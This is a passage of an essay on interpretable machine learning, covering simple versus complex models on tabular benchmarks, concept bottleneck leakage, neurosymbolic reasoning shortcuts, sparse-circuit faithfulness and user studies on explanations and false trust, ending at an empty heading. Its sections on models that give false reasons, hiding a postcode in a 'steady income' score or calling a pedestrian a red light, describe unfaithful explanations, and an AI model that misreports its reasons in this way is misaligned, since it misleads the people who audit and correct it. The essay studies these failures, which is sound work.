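The argument that simple models can be nearly as accurate as complex ones starts with noise in the data. Two applicants may fill in identical forms, but one loses her job and defaults while the other repays. A model that sees only the forms can't tell them apart. When such cases are common, even the best model makes many mistakes, and many different models come close to its accuracy. If this set of good models is large enough, it contains neighbourhoods of similar models. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) adds assumptions under which some of these models must be simple. *Amazing Things* gives a version that assumes every complex model has a simple one close to it, so each large enough neighbourhood contains a simple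 model that is nearly as accurate as the best.

The argument depends mostly on the assumption that for every complex model, some simple model makes almost the same predictions. If that is true, the most accurate complex model can be replaced by a simple one with little loss of accuracy. People disagree about whether the assumption holds for a particular lender's data, and only a comparison can settle it. "Simple" in the mathematics may also mean something like a smoother curve, which isn't necessarily easy for people to understand.

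In a recent essay, Rudin turns the argument into a testable prediction. Complex networks should be more accurate than simple models when the input determines the right answer, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. They should have little or no advantage on noisy problems such as predicting credit risk or rearrest. She writes that on many such problems they "haven't made a dent", and that they can't.

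### Newer networks for tables

Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 cast doubt on this prediction. For *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 datasets and kept 51 that represented real prediction tasks. They excluded data generated by a deterministic formula, so most of the tasks should be noisy in Rudin's sense. *TabArena* uses the rating system used for chess players, in which a 400-point lead means that one method should beat another on ten datasets for every one it loses.

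The table gives some of the results that Cheng, Gao and colleagues reported in *TabAbax* at the end of October 2026. The percentages show how much lower, on average, the best method's error was on each dataset, so smaller numbers are better.

| Method | Rating on all 51 datasets | Shortfall when predicting a category (38 datasets) | Shortfall when predicting a number (13 datasets) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
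| Kumo-Tabular (pretrained neural network) | 1,957 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM (many decision trees combined) | 1,410 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM (additive model) | 1,254 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Random forest (many decision trees combined) | 1,173 | 25.0% | 15.9% |
| Linear model | 988 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

EBM rated higher than the random forest, a standard black box of the 2000s and 2010s, so the older claim that additive models can compete with such methods holds up fairly well. Its rating implies that it would beat LightGBM on about 29% of datasets and Kumo-Tabular on about 2%.

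Kumo-Tabular is one of several "tabular foundation models". Developers typically train such a network on a huge number of other tables, many of them artificial. A lender would then give it the records of past applicants along with the new application, and the network would predict the outcome without further training. Its decisions are especially hard to explain because each depends on all those records as well as on the network's weights.

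The averages don't show how much accuracy a lender would lose, though. If the best model gets 0.5% of cases wrong and a simple one gets 1% wrong, the shortfall is 50%, but the simple model makes only one more mistake in every 200 decisions. If the best model gets 30% wrong and the simple one 31%, the shortfall is about 3%, but there are two more mistakes in every 200 decisions. A few tasks on which both models make very few mistakes could therefore account for much of the average, and Rudin may still be right about credit.

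Results vary a great deal between datasets. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets, using a score on which 1 is perfect. On five of them, the better of two simple models (logistic regression and a decision tree) came within 0.05 of the best black box. On the other two, it was behind by 0.10 and 0.19. On one dataset, logistic regression scored 0.36, while a decision tree scored 0.93 and the best black box 0.97, so someone who tried only logistic regression would have greatly overestimated the gap between simple models and black boxes.

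It is hard to know in advance which simple model to try. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBM and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers. No method was reliably best at predicting categories, and a dataset's characteristics were little help in predicting which would do best. Methods that search for very compact models took much longer to train.

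A lender has to test both kinds of model on its own data to find out how much accuracy, if any, it would lose by using an interpretable one. Rudin wants governments to consider banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions where an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives were. This seems sensible even to someone who doubts her claims about accuracy, because it would show whether the lender was giving up a readable model for ten fewer mistakes in a thousand decisions or for none. Ten fewer mistakes would matter to people who would otherwise be wrongly refused loans, so a real gap in accuracy is a reason to hesitate before choosing the simple model.

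### Images and language

Nearly all of this evidence comes from tables whose columns have a clear meaning. An additive model needs each input to mean the same thing every time. "Income" does, but a given pixel may show a bird's beak in one photograph and the sky in the next, so a separate curve for that pixel would be useless. The same is true of the tenth word of a letter. No rule list, scoring system or additive model comes close to large networks at describing photographs or answering questions in ordinary language, and Rudin accepts that complex networks dominate both fields.

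Rudin and her colleagues have tried to make some image networks partly readable by adding a layer that compares parts of a photograph with parts of training photographs, such as the head and throat of a clay-coloured sparrow. The network names the species by adding up the weighted similarities. Rudin reports that these networks were about as accurate as the originals. A viewer can inspect the final sum, which is the real basis for the answer. But a neural network still calculates each similarity, so the viewer can't be sure whether it matched two heads by shape, colour or lighting.

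### Whether people can follow these models

Some models classed as interpretable are hard to understand in practice. Weld and Bansal warn that people won't understand an additive model if they are confused about what its terms mean, and that too many terms may overwhelm them. Few doctors could keep all 56 terms of the pneumonia model in mind. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a study of real policy problems in which interpretable models were not inherently more explainable than black boxes.

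Koike (2026), in *BAM*, complains that EBM and similar methods learn charts so irregular that practitioners can't meaningfully interpret them or check them against what they know. He restricts each pair term to a simple bell-shaped hill. On six datasets, his method was about as accurate as standard additive models and came close to GA²Ms. So making a model easier to read can slightly reduce its accuracy, even when the model already counts as interpretable.

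An additive model too large to understand as a whole still has one advantage over a neural network, because each decision is a sum of named contributions. An auditor can add them up and check that the lender reported them correctly. The lender can also give a refused applicant the complete list, and her lawyer can see how much each fact counted without experimenting on the model.

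## Systems that put human concepts or symbolic rules between network and decision

Rule lists and additive models can't interpret a photograph or a bank statement, so a designer who wants readable decisions about such inputs must use a neural network for part of the work. Several designs do this but route the decision, or its explanation, through terms people already use. The benefit to a user depends on whether her question is about the readable part or the neural part.

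### Deciding by way of named concepts

In a concept bottleneck model, a neural network scores the input on a list of named concepts, and a simple formula combines those scores into a decision. Pang Wei Koh and colleagues introduced the standard version in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020). One of their models scored photographs of birds on 112 features, such as wing colour, and used only those scores to classify each bird as one of 200 species.

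Suppose a lender uses a model like this to read bank statements. The network gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 for "steady income" (*s*) and another for "missed payments" (*m*), and the lender approves the loan if

3*s* − 2*m* > 2

An applicant who scores 0.9 on both gets a total of 0.9, so the lender refuses her. The formula is the last step of the decision, so the lender can truthfully tell her that missed payments lowered her total by 1.8 points. If she proves that she paid on time, an officer can set *m* to 0. Her total rises to 2.7 and she gets the loan. Koh and colleagues tested such corrections on a task of grading knee X-rays and found that correcting two concepts reduced the model's error by roughly a quarter.

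The formula doesn't show why the network gave her 0.9 for missed payments. That part of the decision is as opaque as in any other network.

Developers can train the two stages separately, or together by minimising

error of the decision + λ × total error of the concept scores

where λ sets how much the concepts matter. With joint training, the bird model identified about 80% of birds correctly, compared with about 83% for an ordinary network and 76% when the stages were trained separately. On the X-rays the bottleneck cost nothing. The loss of accuracy is therefore often small, provided that the listed concepts cover most of what matters.

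Labeling may be a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy, because people have to mark the concepts in every training example. Li and Huai (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Language Guidance for Concept Bottleneck Models*, note that this takes a great deal of expert knowledge and work. Some developers have language models supply the labels, but those labels can be wrong. Li and Huai's method estimates how uncertain each one is and accounts for that uncertainty during training.

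### Scores that carry more than their names

The training formula also lets the network hide information in the scores. Suppose people in postcode A default more often than people in postcode B with equally steady incomes, and the network can read the address on the statement. It might then score two similar applicants like this:

| Postcode | Steady income | Missed payments | Total | Lender's decision |
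| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B | 0.9 | 0 | 2.7 | Approve |
| A | 0.6 | 0 | 1.8 | Refuse |

Both applicants do have steady incomes, and any score above 0.5 counts as "yes", so both scores would pass as correct in a test of the concepts. The lender would apply its formula exactly and tell the second applicant that her income wasn't steady enough, when the real reason was her postcode. Researchers call this leakage, because a concept's score carries information beyond what its name describes.

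Training allows leakage when the leakage improves predictions enough. With the usual measure of error, −log(score) for a concept that is present, lowering the score from 0.9 to 0.6 adds about 0.4 to the concept error. If λ is 0.1, that adds only 0.04 to the total error that training minimises, so the total still falls if information about the postcode reduces the decision error by more than 0.04. The officer's ability to correct mistakes helps little here, because the model already classifies the applicant's income as steady.

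Anita Mahinpei and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021). One of their models used only two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. For any other digit, the right answer to both is "no", which gives no clue to whether the digit is odd or even. But the model's concept scores still predicted this better than chance.

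One remedy is to round every score to 0 or 1 before applying the formula. Both applicants in the table would then get 3 points and a loan. But rounding also discards legitimate detail, such as how steady an income is, and may make the model less accurate. By contrast, Concept Embedding Models relax the bottleneck to recover accuracy, according to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They replace each single score with a list of numbers, which can carry much more hidden information, such as an applicant's postcode.

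A lender can test for leakage by altering the address on a statement and checking whether the score for steady income changes. This applies the earlier counterfactual test to a concept instead of the decision.

### Concept layers in language models

A language model has no obvious short list of concepts, so developers have tried several ways to get one, which *Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) surveys. Text Bottleneck Models classify a text through concepts stated in ordinary language, which another language model often proposes. Other designs insert a concept layer into a larger model, sometimes choosing the concepts from an existing body of organised knowledge. *Gated Concept Adapters* also presents its own method, in which the network learns its own concept dimensions at several layers. This avoids the labelling work, but someone then has to work out what each dimension represents, much as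 Lindsey and colleagues had to with the features in Claude.

Steerling, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, is the most ambitious of these models. It has more than 100,000 concepts, far more than earlier bottlenecks, and its developers hope to reach millions. The design is additive, so a user can in principle see how much each concept contributed to the next word. But no team of experts could check 100,000 concept names by hand, and a wrong name would mislead the user even if the contributions were calculated correctly.

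Designers also have to decide what to do with the residual, which is whatever the network computes that no listed concept captures. Discarding it may make the model write worse, but if it affects the output, a faithful explanation has to include how much of the answer came from it. The added components also make the model larger. In *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026), toy language models with 623 concepts need between 4.9 and 9.8 million parameters, compared with 4.2 million for a plain model on the same base.

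### A network that feeds a rule engine

A neurosymbolic system can replace the simple formula with explicit rules. Paul, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Explanations for Neuro-Symbolic AI*, describe one that compares two handwritten binary numbers. A network reads each digit separately, and a rule then decides whether the first number is larger:

4*a* + 2*b* + *c* > 4*x* + 2*y* + *z*

Suppose the network reads 000 and 101, and the rule returns "no". A program can search for the smallest set of digits that guarantees this answer. Here that set is *a* = 0 and *x* = 1, because the first number can then be at most 3 and the second must be at least 4. This explanation is provably correct about the rule, and it omits the other four digits because they couldn't have changed the result.

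The program then has to explain why the network read *a* as 0. It looks for a minimal set of pixels that guarantees the reading, at least for images within a set distance of the original. The guarantee is sound, but the pixels explain little about why the network read the digit that way, and Paul and colleagues still call the network "an opaque black-box". Dividing the task between network and rule helps because a network that reads one digit is much smaller than one that does the whole comparison, and because the rule identifies which readings need explaining.

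### Right decisions from false labels

All of this assumes that the network's labels match the concepts they name. If they don't, a system can apply its rule perfectly and still give false reasons. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. Its training data pairs photographs with the correct action but doesn't mark which photographs contain pedestrians. The car can label pedestrians as red lights and still get every action right, because it has to stop for both.

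If this car stops at a green light because its network has labelled a pedestrian as a red light, a passenger who asks why will be told that the light was red. The car applied its rule and stopped correctly, but the explanation is false. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. It becomes dangerous if engineers reuse the network in an ambulance and add a rule that lets it ignore red lights in an emergency. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) uses a similar rule, which lets the car proceed in an emergency if there are no pedestrians. The mislabelled pedestrian would not count as one, so the car would proceed.

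It is possible to count the shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues count every labelling α that satisfies

β(α(*g*)) = β(*g*) for every situation *g* in the training data

Here α turns the true facts of a situation into the network's labels, and β applies the rule. If the only facts are whether there is a pedestrian and whether the light is red, there are four kinds of scene. The car should go in one and stop in the other three. The network has to label the "go" scene correctly, but it can give each "stop" scene any of the three combinations of labels that mean "stop". So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 labellings lead to the right action in every scene, but 26 of them mislabel at least one scene.

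More photographs of the same four kinds won't remove any of these shortcuts, because all 27 labellings give the right action every time. Also training the network on the emergency rule would leave four labellings, three of them false. Those three are always right about pedestrians and wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is present, which is a much less dangerous mistake.

Another remedy is to make the network classify each concept independently, so that its output for the light can't depend on whether there is a pedestrian. In this small example, that rules out every labelling except the true one. This is easy to do when each concept has its own image, as with separate handwritten digits, but harder when a pedestrian and a traffic light appear in the same photograph.

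### How often shortcuts occur

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neurosymbolic system to add two handwritten digits. The training data included every combination of digits but labelled each pair only with its sum. A network that processes both digits together can read a 3 and a 5 as two 4s and still get 8. Among models that had learned to add almost perfectly, between 83% and 100% had learned to misidentify digits, depending on the system. When the researchers made the network process each digit separately, none had.

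Reading the digits separately wasn't enough when the training data were incomplete. In another experiment, the systems were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. On a scale where 100 is perfect, their sums scored between 85 and 99, but their digits scored less than 1. No single remedy fixed this for all three systems. Combining three remedies, including labels for some of the digits, raised the digit score above 96 for two systems but only to 47 for the third. In a separate test with a few pairs of digits, training on sums and products together raised the digit score from zero to at least 98 for all three systems.

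The researchers then used DeepProbLog on real driving scenes, with 21 concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog guarantees that its actions obey the safety rules. Both scores in the table run from 0 to 100 and fall when the system misses something or reports something that isn't there.

| Training | Score for actions | Score for concepts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Actions, with a penalty for overusing a few labels | 72.1 | 48.1 |
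| Actions and concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
| Actions, concept labels and the penalty | 68.3 | 61.7 |

The version that chose actions best was wrong about the scene much of the time, and an inspector who checked only whether it obeyed the rules would not have noticed. Labelling the concepts improved the reasons by about 21 points and made the actions about three points worse. That seems worthwhile for anyone who needs to rely on the reasons, though at a score of 61 many of them are still false. Some of the human labels were also poor, especially those needed for left turns.

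Later work has looked for less demanding remedies. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that methods without concept labels work in limited settings but fail on a harder set of tests. It proposes a network built around prototypes (typical examples of each concept) and argues that this leaves far fewer shortcuts if the network's activations for each concept form distinct clusters.

Shortcuts that are hard to detect from a system's decisions are easier to detect from its labels. An engineer could collect a few hundred photographs with known contents and check whether the network labels them correctly. She could also erase the pedestrian from a photograph and see whether the "red light" label disappears. Either check would reveal the car's fault before anyone used its network in an ambulance.

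### Explaining an opaque system in the user's vocabulary

A symbolic interface leaves the network alone and puts human terms only in the explanation. Kambhampati and colleagues describe a system that Sarath Sreedharan and others in their group built in 2020 to explain sequences of actions. It works as follows:

1. The user lists concepts she understands and supplies examples with and without each one. The system trains a classifier to recognise each concept.
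2. She asks why the AI chose its plan over the one she expected.
3. The system draws samples from the opaque model or simulator and records which concepts are present when an action succeeds.
4. It uses the samples to build the missing part of a simple symbolic model. This may be a precondition, meaning something that must be true for an action to work, or an estimate of what the action costs.
5. It gives this to the user as the explanation, along with a level of uncertainty.

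A warehouse robot, for example, might take a long route instead of going through a door. The user has listed "carrying a badge" and "battery more than half full" as possible preconditions for using the door. If a sampled robot gets through with a low battery, the system can rule out the battery precondition. If every robot that gets through has a badge, the badge becomes more likely to be required.

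A simple calculation shows how quickly this evidence builds up. Suppose the badge is equally likely to be required or not, and robots carry one half the time anyway. After *n* successes, all with badges, the probability that the badge is required is

1 / (1 + 0.5ⁿ)

This is 67% after one success and 97% after five. The real system also accounts for classifier errors, so its estimates are less certain for concepts the classifiers recognise poorly.

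If none of the listed concepts can explain the plan, the system infers that its vocabulary may be incomplete and can prompt the user for more concepts. Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that it could highlight the relevant part of an image to help the user name the missing concept. If a system exceeds human abilities, people may have no word for the concept, and the system would have to teach it to them.

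This only partly addresses the earlier worry that a limited vocabulary would force the system to give a wrong reason. Suppose a key opens the door, robots always carry the key and badge together, and "key" isn't on the list. The badge will be present at every success, so the system will name the badge with high confidence and fail to detect that a concept is missing. Sampling robots that carry a badge but no key would reveal the mistake, but it may not occur to anyone to do so.

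No part of such an explanation is faithful by construction, and Kambhampati and colleagues describe the symbolic models as post hoc. But the interface does not reduce the AI's accuracy, because the AI still decides exactly as it did before. It also gives users a measure of uncertainty, which the attribution scores in a lender's letter usually lack.

### Robots that display their own reasoning

The robots that Nirenburg and colleagues describe also use preconditions, but check them as part of the decision. In the demonstration, a man named Danny asks two simulated robots, a drone and a ground vehicle, to find his keys. The preconditions of the plan for finding a lost object are that the ground vehicle, which leads the team, must know what the object is, what it looks like and where someone last saw it. Danny's request supplies only the first, so the ground vehicle asks him about the other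 two before it starts.

Panels on the screen show the robots' interpretation of each message, their agendas and their "thoughts". If Danny wonders why the robot asked where he had last seen the keys, the panel shows the unmet precondition. This explanation is faithful by construction because the precondition caused the question, whereas Sreedharan's system would have to infer the precondition from samples.

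Some translation is still needed, because the robots reason in a formal language of unambiguous concepts and the panels show their reasoning in English. Reports also vary with the listener: the ground vehicle gives the drone the keys' compass direction from the couch, but tells Danny that they are *behind* it. These translations are much safer than a description of a network's activations, because each formal concept already has a definition that the software uses.

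The panels leave out what the learned modules do, including how the robots recognise objects, move and search within a room. People must also write the knowledge that the robots reason with, which is a lot of work even for a search of one flat.

Nirenburg and colleagues present a demonstration but report no trial with users, so their paper can't show whether the panels help anyone understand the robots or catch their mistakes. *Symbols and Neurons*, a July 2026 review by Stan, Sciavicco and Napoletano, examined 273 studies that combined symbolic methods with deep learning and found that few involved human participants.

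### Language models with most connections removed

Another approach is to make the network itself easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at OpenAI on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each part of the network to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand remained. Each neuron could therefore use only a few connections, which discouraged the network from spreading a concept over many neurons.

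The researchers then looked for circuits, the smallest sets of parts that could do a given task. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit they found works in two steps:

1. One neuron becomes active at any opening quotation mark. A second is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in a text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end. This determines which closing mark the model writes.

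The whole circuit has nine connections. It still did the task almost perfectly when the researchers froze the rest of the model at average values, and the model did badly when they removed the circuit. Across 20 simple tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

A second circuit provides better evidence because it led to a surprising prediction. To decide whether to close a list with one bracket or two, a model averaged a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text. If this account was right, a very long nested list should dilute the average and make the model close it with one bracket instead of two. When researchers tested this, the complete model made that mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A merely plausible explanation, such as "it counts the brackets", would have predicted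 that the model would close the list correctly.

These models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and at a fixed size, removing more weights makes a model less capable. Gao and colleagues think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most advanced ones. Understanding each circuit took about a day of a researcher's work, even though the team had chosen tasks that looked simple. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) also reports that large parts of the models' computation remain unexplained.

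### Whether the circuits describe the real model

The connections of a sparse model are real by construction, but a circuit still describes what the model would do with most of its parts switched off. A 2026 replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, found that this description can be misleading. It confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, then searched for a circuit that could perform an absurd task, which was to continue a sentence opening such as "when Leo ran" with "is" for a man's name and "when" for a woman's. A circuit with about 30 parts did this with more than 95% accuracy, although there was no reason for the original model to have learned the task. A circuit for the sensible task of choosing between "he" and "she" needed about ten parts.

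Another test used sentences such as "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged …", where the model should write "her". The search used only sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the gender of the first name or by choosing the opposite gender to the second. If both people are women, only the first method works. The original model was right 81% of the time on sentences with two women, so it must generally have matched the first name. Many of the circuits were almost always wrong on them, so the search had found a method the model wasn't using.

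The replication attributes the problem to the search for circuits and does not settle whether sparse training is worthwhile. It also set the unused parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their average values, which may give larger but more faithful circuits. The bracket circuit is less open to this objection because its prediction held in the complete model.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied individual weights without choosing a task. They removed one weight at a time from a model and had a language model write a short rule for when that weight mattered, such as "after a verb of speech". They accepted a rule only if it also worked on new text. By their strictest measure, 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 0.4% to 1.5% in two ordinary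 models. This is a large improvement, but the other 85% had no reliable rule, and a rule for when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does.

Limiting how many neurons are active, rather than how many connections a model has, may reduce its performance less. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small model on children's stories and allowed only eight of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's main processing block to be active at once. A language model given a description of a neuron could predict whether it would be active with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for neurons in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 50% for guessing.

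Eleven neurons were enough to give "eat" 95% of its original probability as the next word in "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". One of them represented hunger, and reversing it made "eat" much less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" more likely. Removing all 11 left "eat" with a fifth of its original probability, so other parts of the network also contributed.

The readable model's blocks were eight times as wide as those of the ordinary model it matched. Korznikov and colleagues estimate that reducing the number of active neurons from 64 to eight requires blocks only about 2.3 times as wide, and they hope larger models could be readable without writing worse. Their evidence comes from a five-layer network that writes stories for small children, and nobody has yet shown that the same trade of width for readability works in a model that could assess a mortgage.

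## Experiments on what explanations do to users

Users who get no explanation may not know when to reject an AI system's answer, and an unfaithful explanation may lead them to accept an answer they would otherwise have questioned. Researchers have mostly studied overreliance, which means accepting an AI system's wrong answers. But people can also reject right answers, so an experiment has to count both kinds of mistake.

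### Empty explanations

Some explanations have the form of a reason but add no information. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go ahead of people at a library photocopier. When the researcher had only five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier. The empty reason did not increase agreement when the favour was larger.

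Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019) tried something similar with a mock-up of a diet app in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. Each of 30 participants planned meals for an imagined mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, and the app recommended salad for lunch. Ten participants saw no explanations, ten saw real ones, and ten saw empty ones, such as that the app needed the mother's details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. On a five-point scale of trust in the algorithm and its recommendations, the typical answer was 3 without explanations, 4 with empty ones and 5 with real ones. With only ten people in each group, chance could account for much of the difference between groups.

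A larger experiment, reported in *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025), tested whether people learn anything from empty explanations. The 189 American participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start drawing Social Security, the US state pension, to collect the most money over their lives. They practised on ten cases, and the software showed them the best age each time. One group saw only that age. Another also saw empty explanations, such as that filing at 70 "produces the most benefits in the long run". The third instead saw useful explanations along with the age, such as that someone with a long life ahead should wait for larger monthly payments.

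On ten new cases without help, people who had seen useful explanations were wrong by an average of 2.52 years, compared with 3.05 years for those who had seen empty explanations and 2.87 for those who had seen none. The useful explanations clearly did better than the empty ones. Their advantage over no explanation was less certain, because it was statistically significant for the bonuses people earned but not for the average error. Yet the two groups that had seen explanations were equally satisfied with the software.

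A company that judged its explanations by customer satisfaction would therefore have had no reason to write the useful ones. The empty explanations did little harm here, since people who saw them did about as well as people who saw none. But they weren't false, so the experiment doesn't show the effect of false ones.

### False trust

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) studied whether explanations help people recognise wrong answers that they can't check for themselves. High-school graduates each judged eight answers that the AI model DeepSeek R1 had given to questions from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Four of the eight answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for every correct judgment.

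Palod and colleagues randomly assigned 25 participants to each of five conditions. One group saw only the answer, a second also saw the model's full reasoning, and a third saw a summary of that reasoning. The last two groups saw arguments that a different model had written afterwards. One of these groups saw only arguments for the answer, and the other saw arguments for and against it.

False trust is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If a user accepts ten answers and four are wrong, her false trust is 40%.

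| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% |

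The paper's introduction states that reasoning and after-the-fact arguments increased false trust compared with the answer alone, but in its results the group that saw only the answer had the highest false trust. The full reasoning barely changed how often people accepted wrong answers and led them to accept many more right ones. One-sided arguments increased acceptance of both, so they come closest to the explanation critics describe, one that persuades regardless of the truth.

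The group shown arguments on both sides had the lowest false trust, and it was the only group to accept more right answers and noticeably fewer wrong ones than the group shown no explanation. But it accepted only about seven fewer wrong answers in every hundred, and each group judged only about a hundred wrong answers. Chance alone would produce a gap of that size roughly three times in ten. An earlier study by Chenglei Si and colleagues (2024) also found that showing people both sides reduced overreliance, though people shown both sides did no better than people who read search results.

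The benefit also varied with whether participants thought they could solve the problem themselves. Among those who thought they might, given time, false trust was lowest with arguments on both sides, at 35.7%, compared with 51.0% for the answer alone. Among those who said they couldn't, false trust was slightly lower with the full reasoning (43.9%) than with arguments on both sides (45.9%).

Participants also said that the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, and the full reasoning in 56.5%. Yet the one-sided arguments came from a model that had played no part in producing the answer, so only the full reasoning could have contributed to that answer.

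### How the error rate changes false trust

False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. Let *e* be the share of its answers that are wrong, *w* the share of wrong answers that people accept, and *r* the share of right answers that they accept. Then

false trust = *ew* / [*ew* + (1 − *e*)*r*]

If people can't tell right answers from wrong ones, *w* equals *r* and false trust equals *e*. Someone who accepted every answer in the experiment would therefore have had false trust of 50%, and the group that saw only the answer did barely better. With an AI that is wrong 10% of the time, the same person would have false trust of 10% without being any more careful.

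The next table applies the acceptance rates from the experiment to an AI that is wrong 10% of the time. It assumes that people would accept right and wrong answers at the same rates as before, although they would probably trust a more accurate AI more.

| What people see with the answer | False trust | Correct judgments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 9.1% | 58.9% |
| Full reasoning | 7.4% | 72.1% |
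| Summary of the reasoning | 7.9% | 64.3% |
| Arguments for the answer | 8.0% | 70.8% |
| Arguments for and against | 7.1% | 66.2% |

Showing people arguments on both sides still produces the least false trust, but no longer the most correct judgments. Out of 1,000 answers, people who saw both sides would accept 47 wrong ones and reject 291 right ones, while people who saw the full reasoning would accept 54 wrong ones and reject 225 right ones. Rejecting another 66 right answers to avoid seven wrong ones is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. That is probably true of a drug that might kill a patient, but not of a film recommendation.

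Someone who accepted every answer without reading anything would be right 90% of the time, and all five groups would also do worse than that. So the condition with the lowest false trust in an experiment where half the answers are wrong isn't necessarily the best for a product that is usually right.

### Arguments for wrong answers

Wrong answers tend to be more convincing when they come with reasons. In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), 589 participants rated news headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), saw an AI's verdict and could then revise their rating. Some saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation from GPT-3, an early language model.

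A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Explanations for false headlines were less persuasive when they didn't logically support the verdict. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were no better protected, and were somewhat more likely to believe a false headline after reading an explanation for it.

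Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. This may be partly because someone who already believes a true headline has little room to believe it more. They call an explanation "deceptive" if it was wrong about the headline, whether or not it described how GPT-3 worked. The experiment therefore measures the harm of arguing for a false claim, which can occur even if the argument reflects the model's reasoning exactly.

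*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) separated an AI's answer from its arguments in a different way. Participants answered 30 two-option questions about subjects such as physics and probability, then got advice on five of them. In one of the four experiments, with 420 participants, some people discussed each question with a language model and others saw only a single line saying that one of the answers was correct. On the last question, which the participant had answered correctly and very confidently, the AI always supported the wrong option. Of the people who saw only the line, 17% changed their answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation.

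On this evidence, people were safer with an unexplained answer than with one backed by a persuasive argument. But the conversations look better on the first four questions. The table shows how many people switched to the AI's answer after initially disagreeing with it, counting only those who never learned which answers were correct.

| AI's answer | After a single line | After a conversation |
| --- | --- | --- |
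| Right | 25% | 81% |
| Wrong | 32% | 48% |

Conversation made people more likely to accept wrong answers, but it raised their acceptance of right answers much more. Without arguments, people couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. Jones and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, and each assistant in it was either always right or always wrong.

The researchers assigned the assistant its answers and told it to argue for them, so none of its arguments was a faithful account of how it had reached an answer. Even so, arguments for right answers seem to have helped people recognise them. This fits Sarkar's view that an explanation of the *answer* can be useful without describing the machine, at least in subjects such as physics, where people can often judge an argument on its merits. But on questions where participants felt very unsure, the assistant was about as persuasive when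 wrong as when right.

Hiring is closer to the lending example, because the person who suffers from a mistake isn't the one who reads the explanation. In the online study *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues showed 218 people the CVs of six job applicants alongside an algorithm's suitability scores. For three applicants, the score was 40% too low. Half of the participants also saw explanations meant to help them notice mistakes in the scores. The explanations made little difference when the scores were accurate, but when the scores were too low, people who saw explanations stayed closer to those scores.

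### Flaws that readers miss

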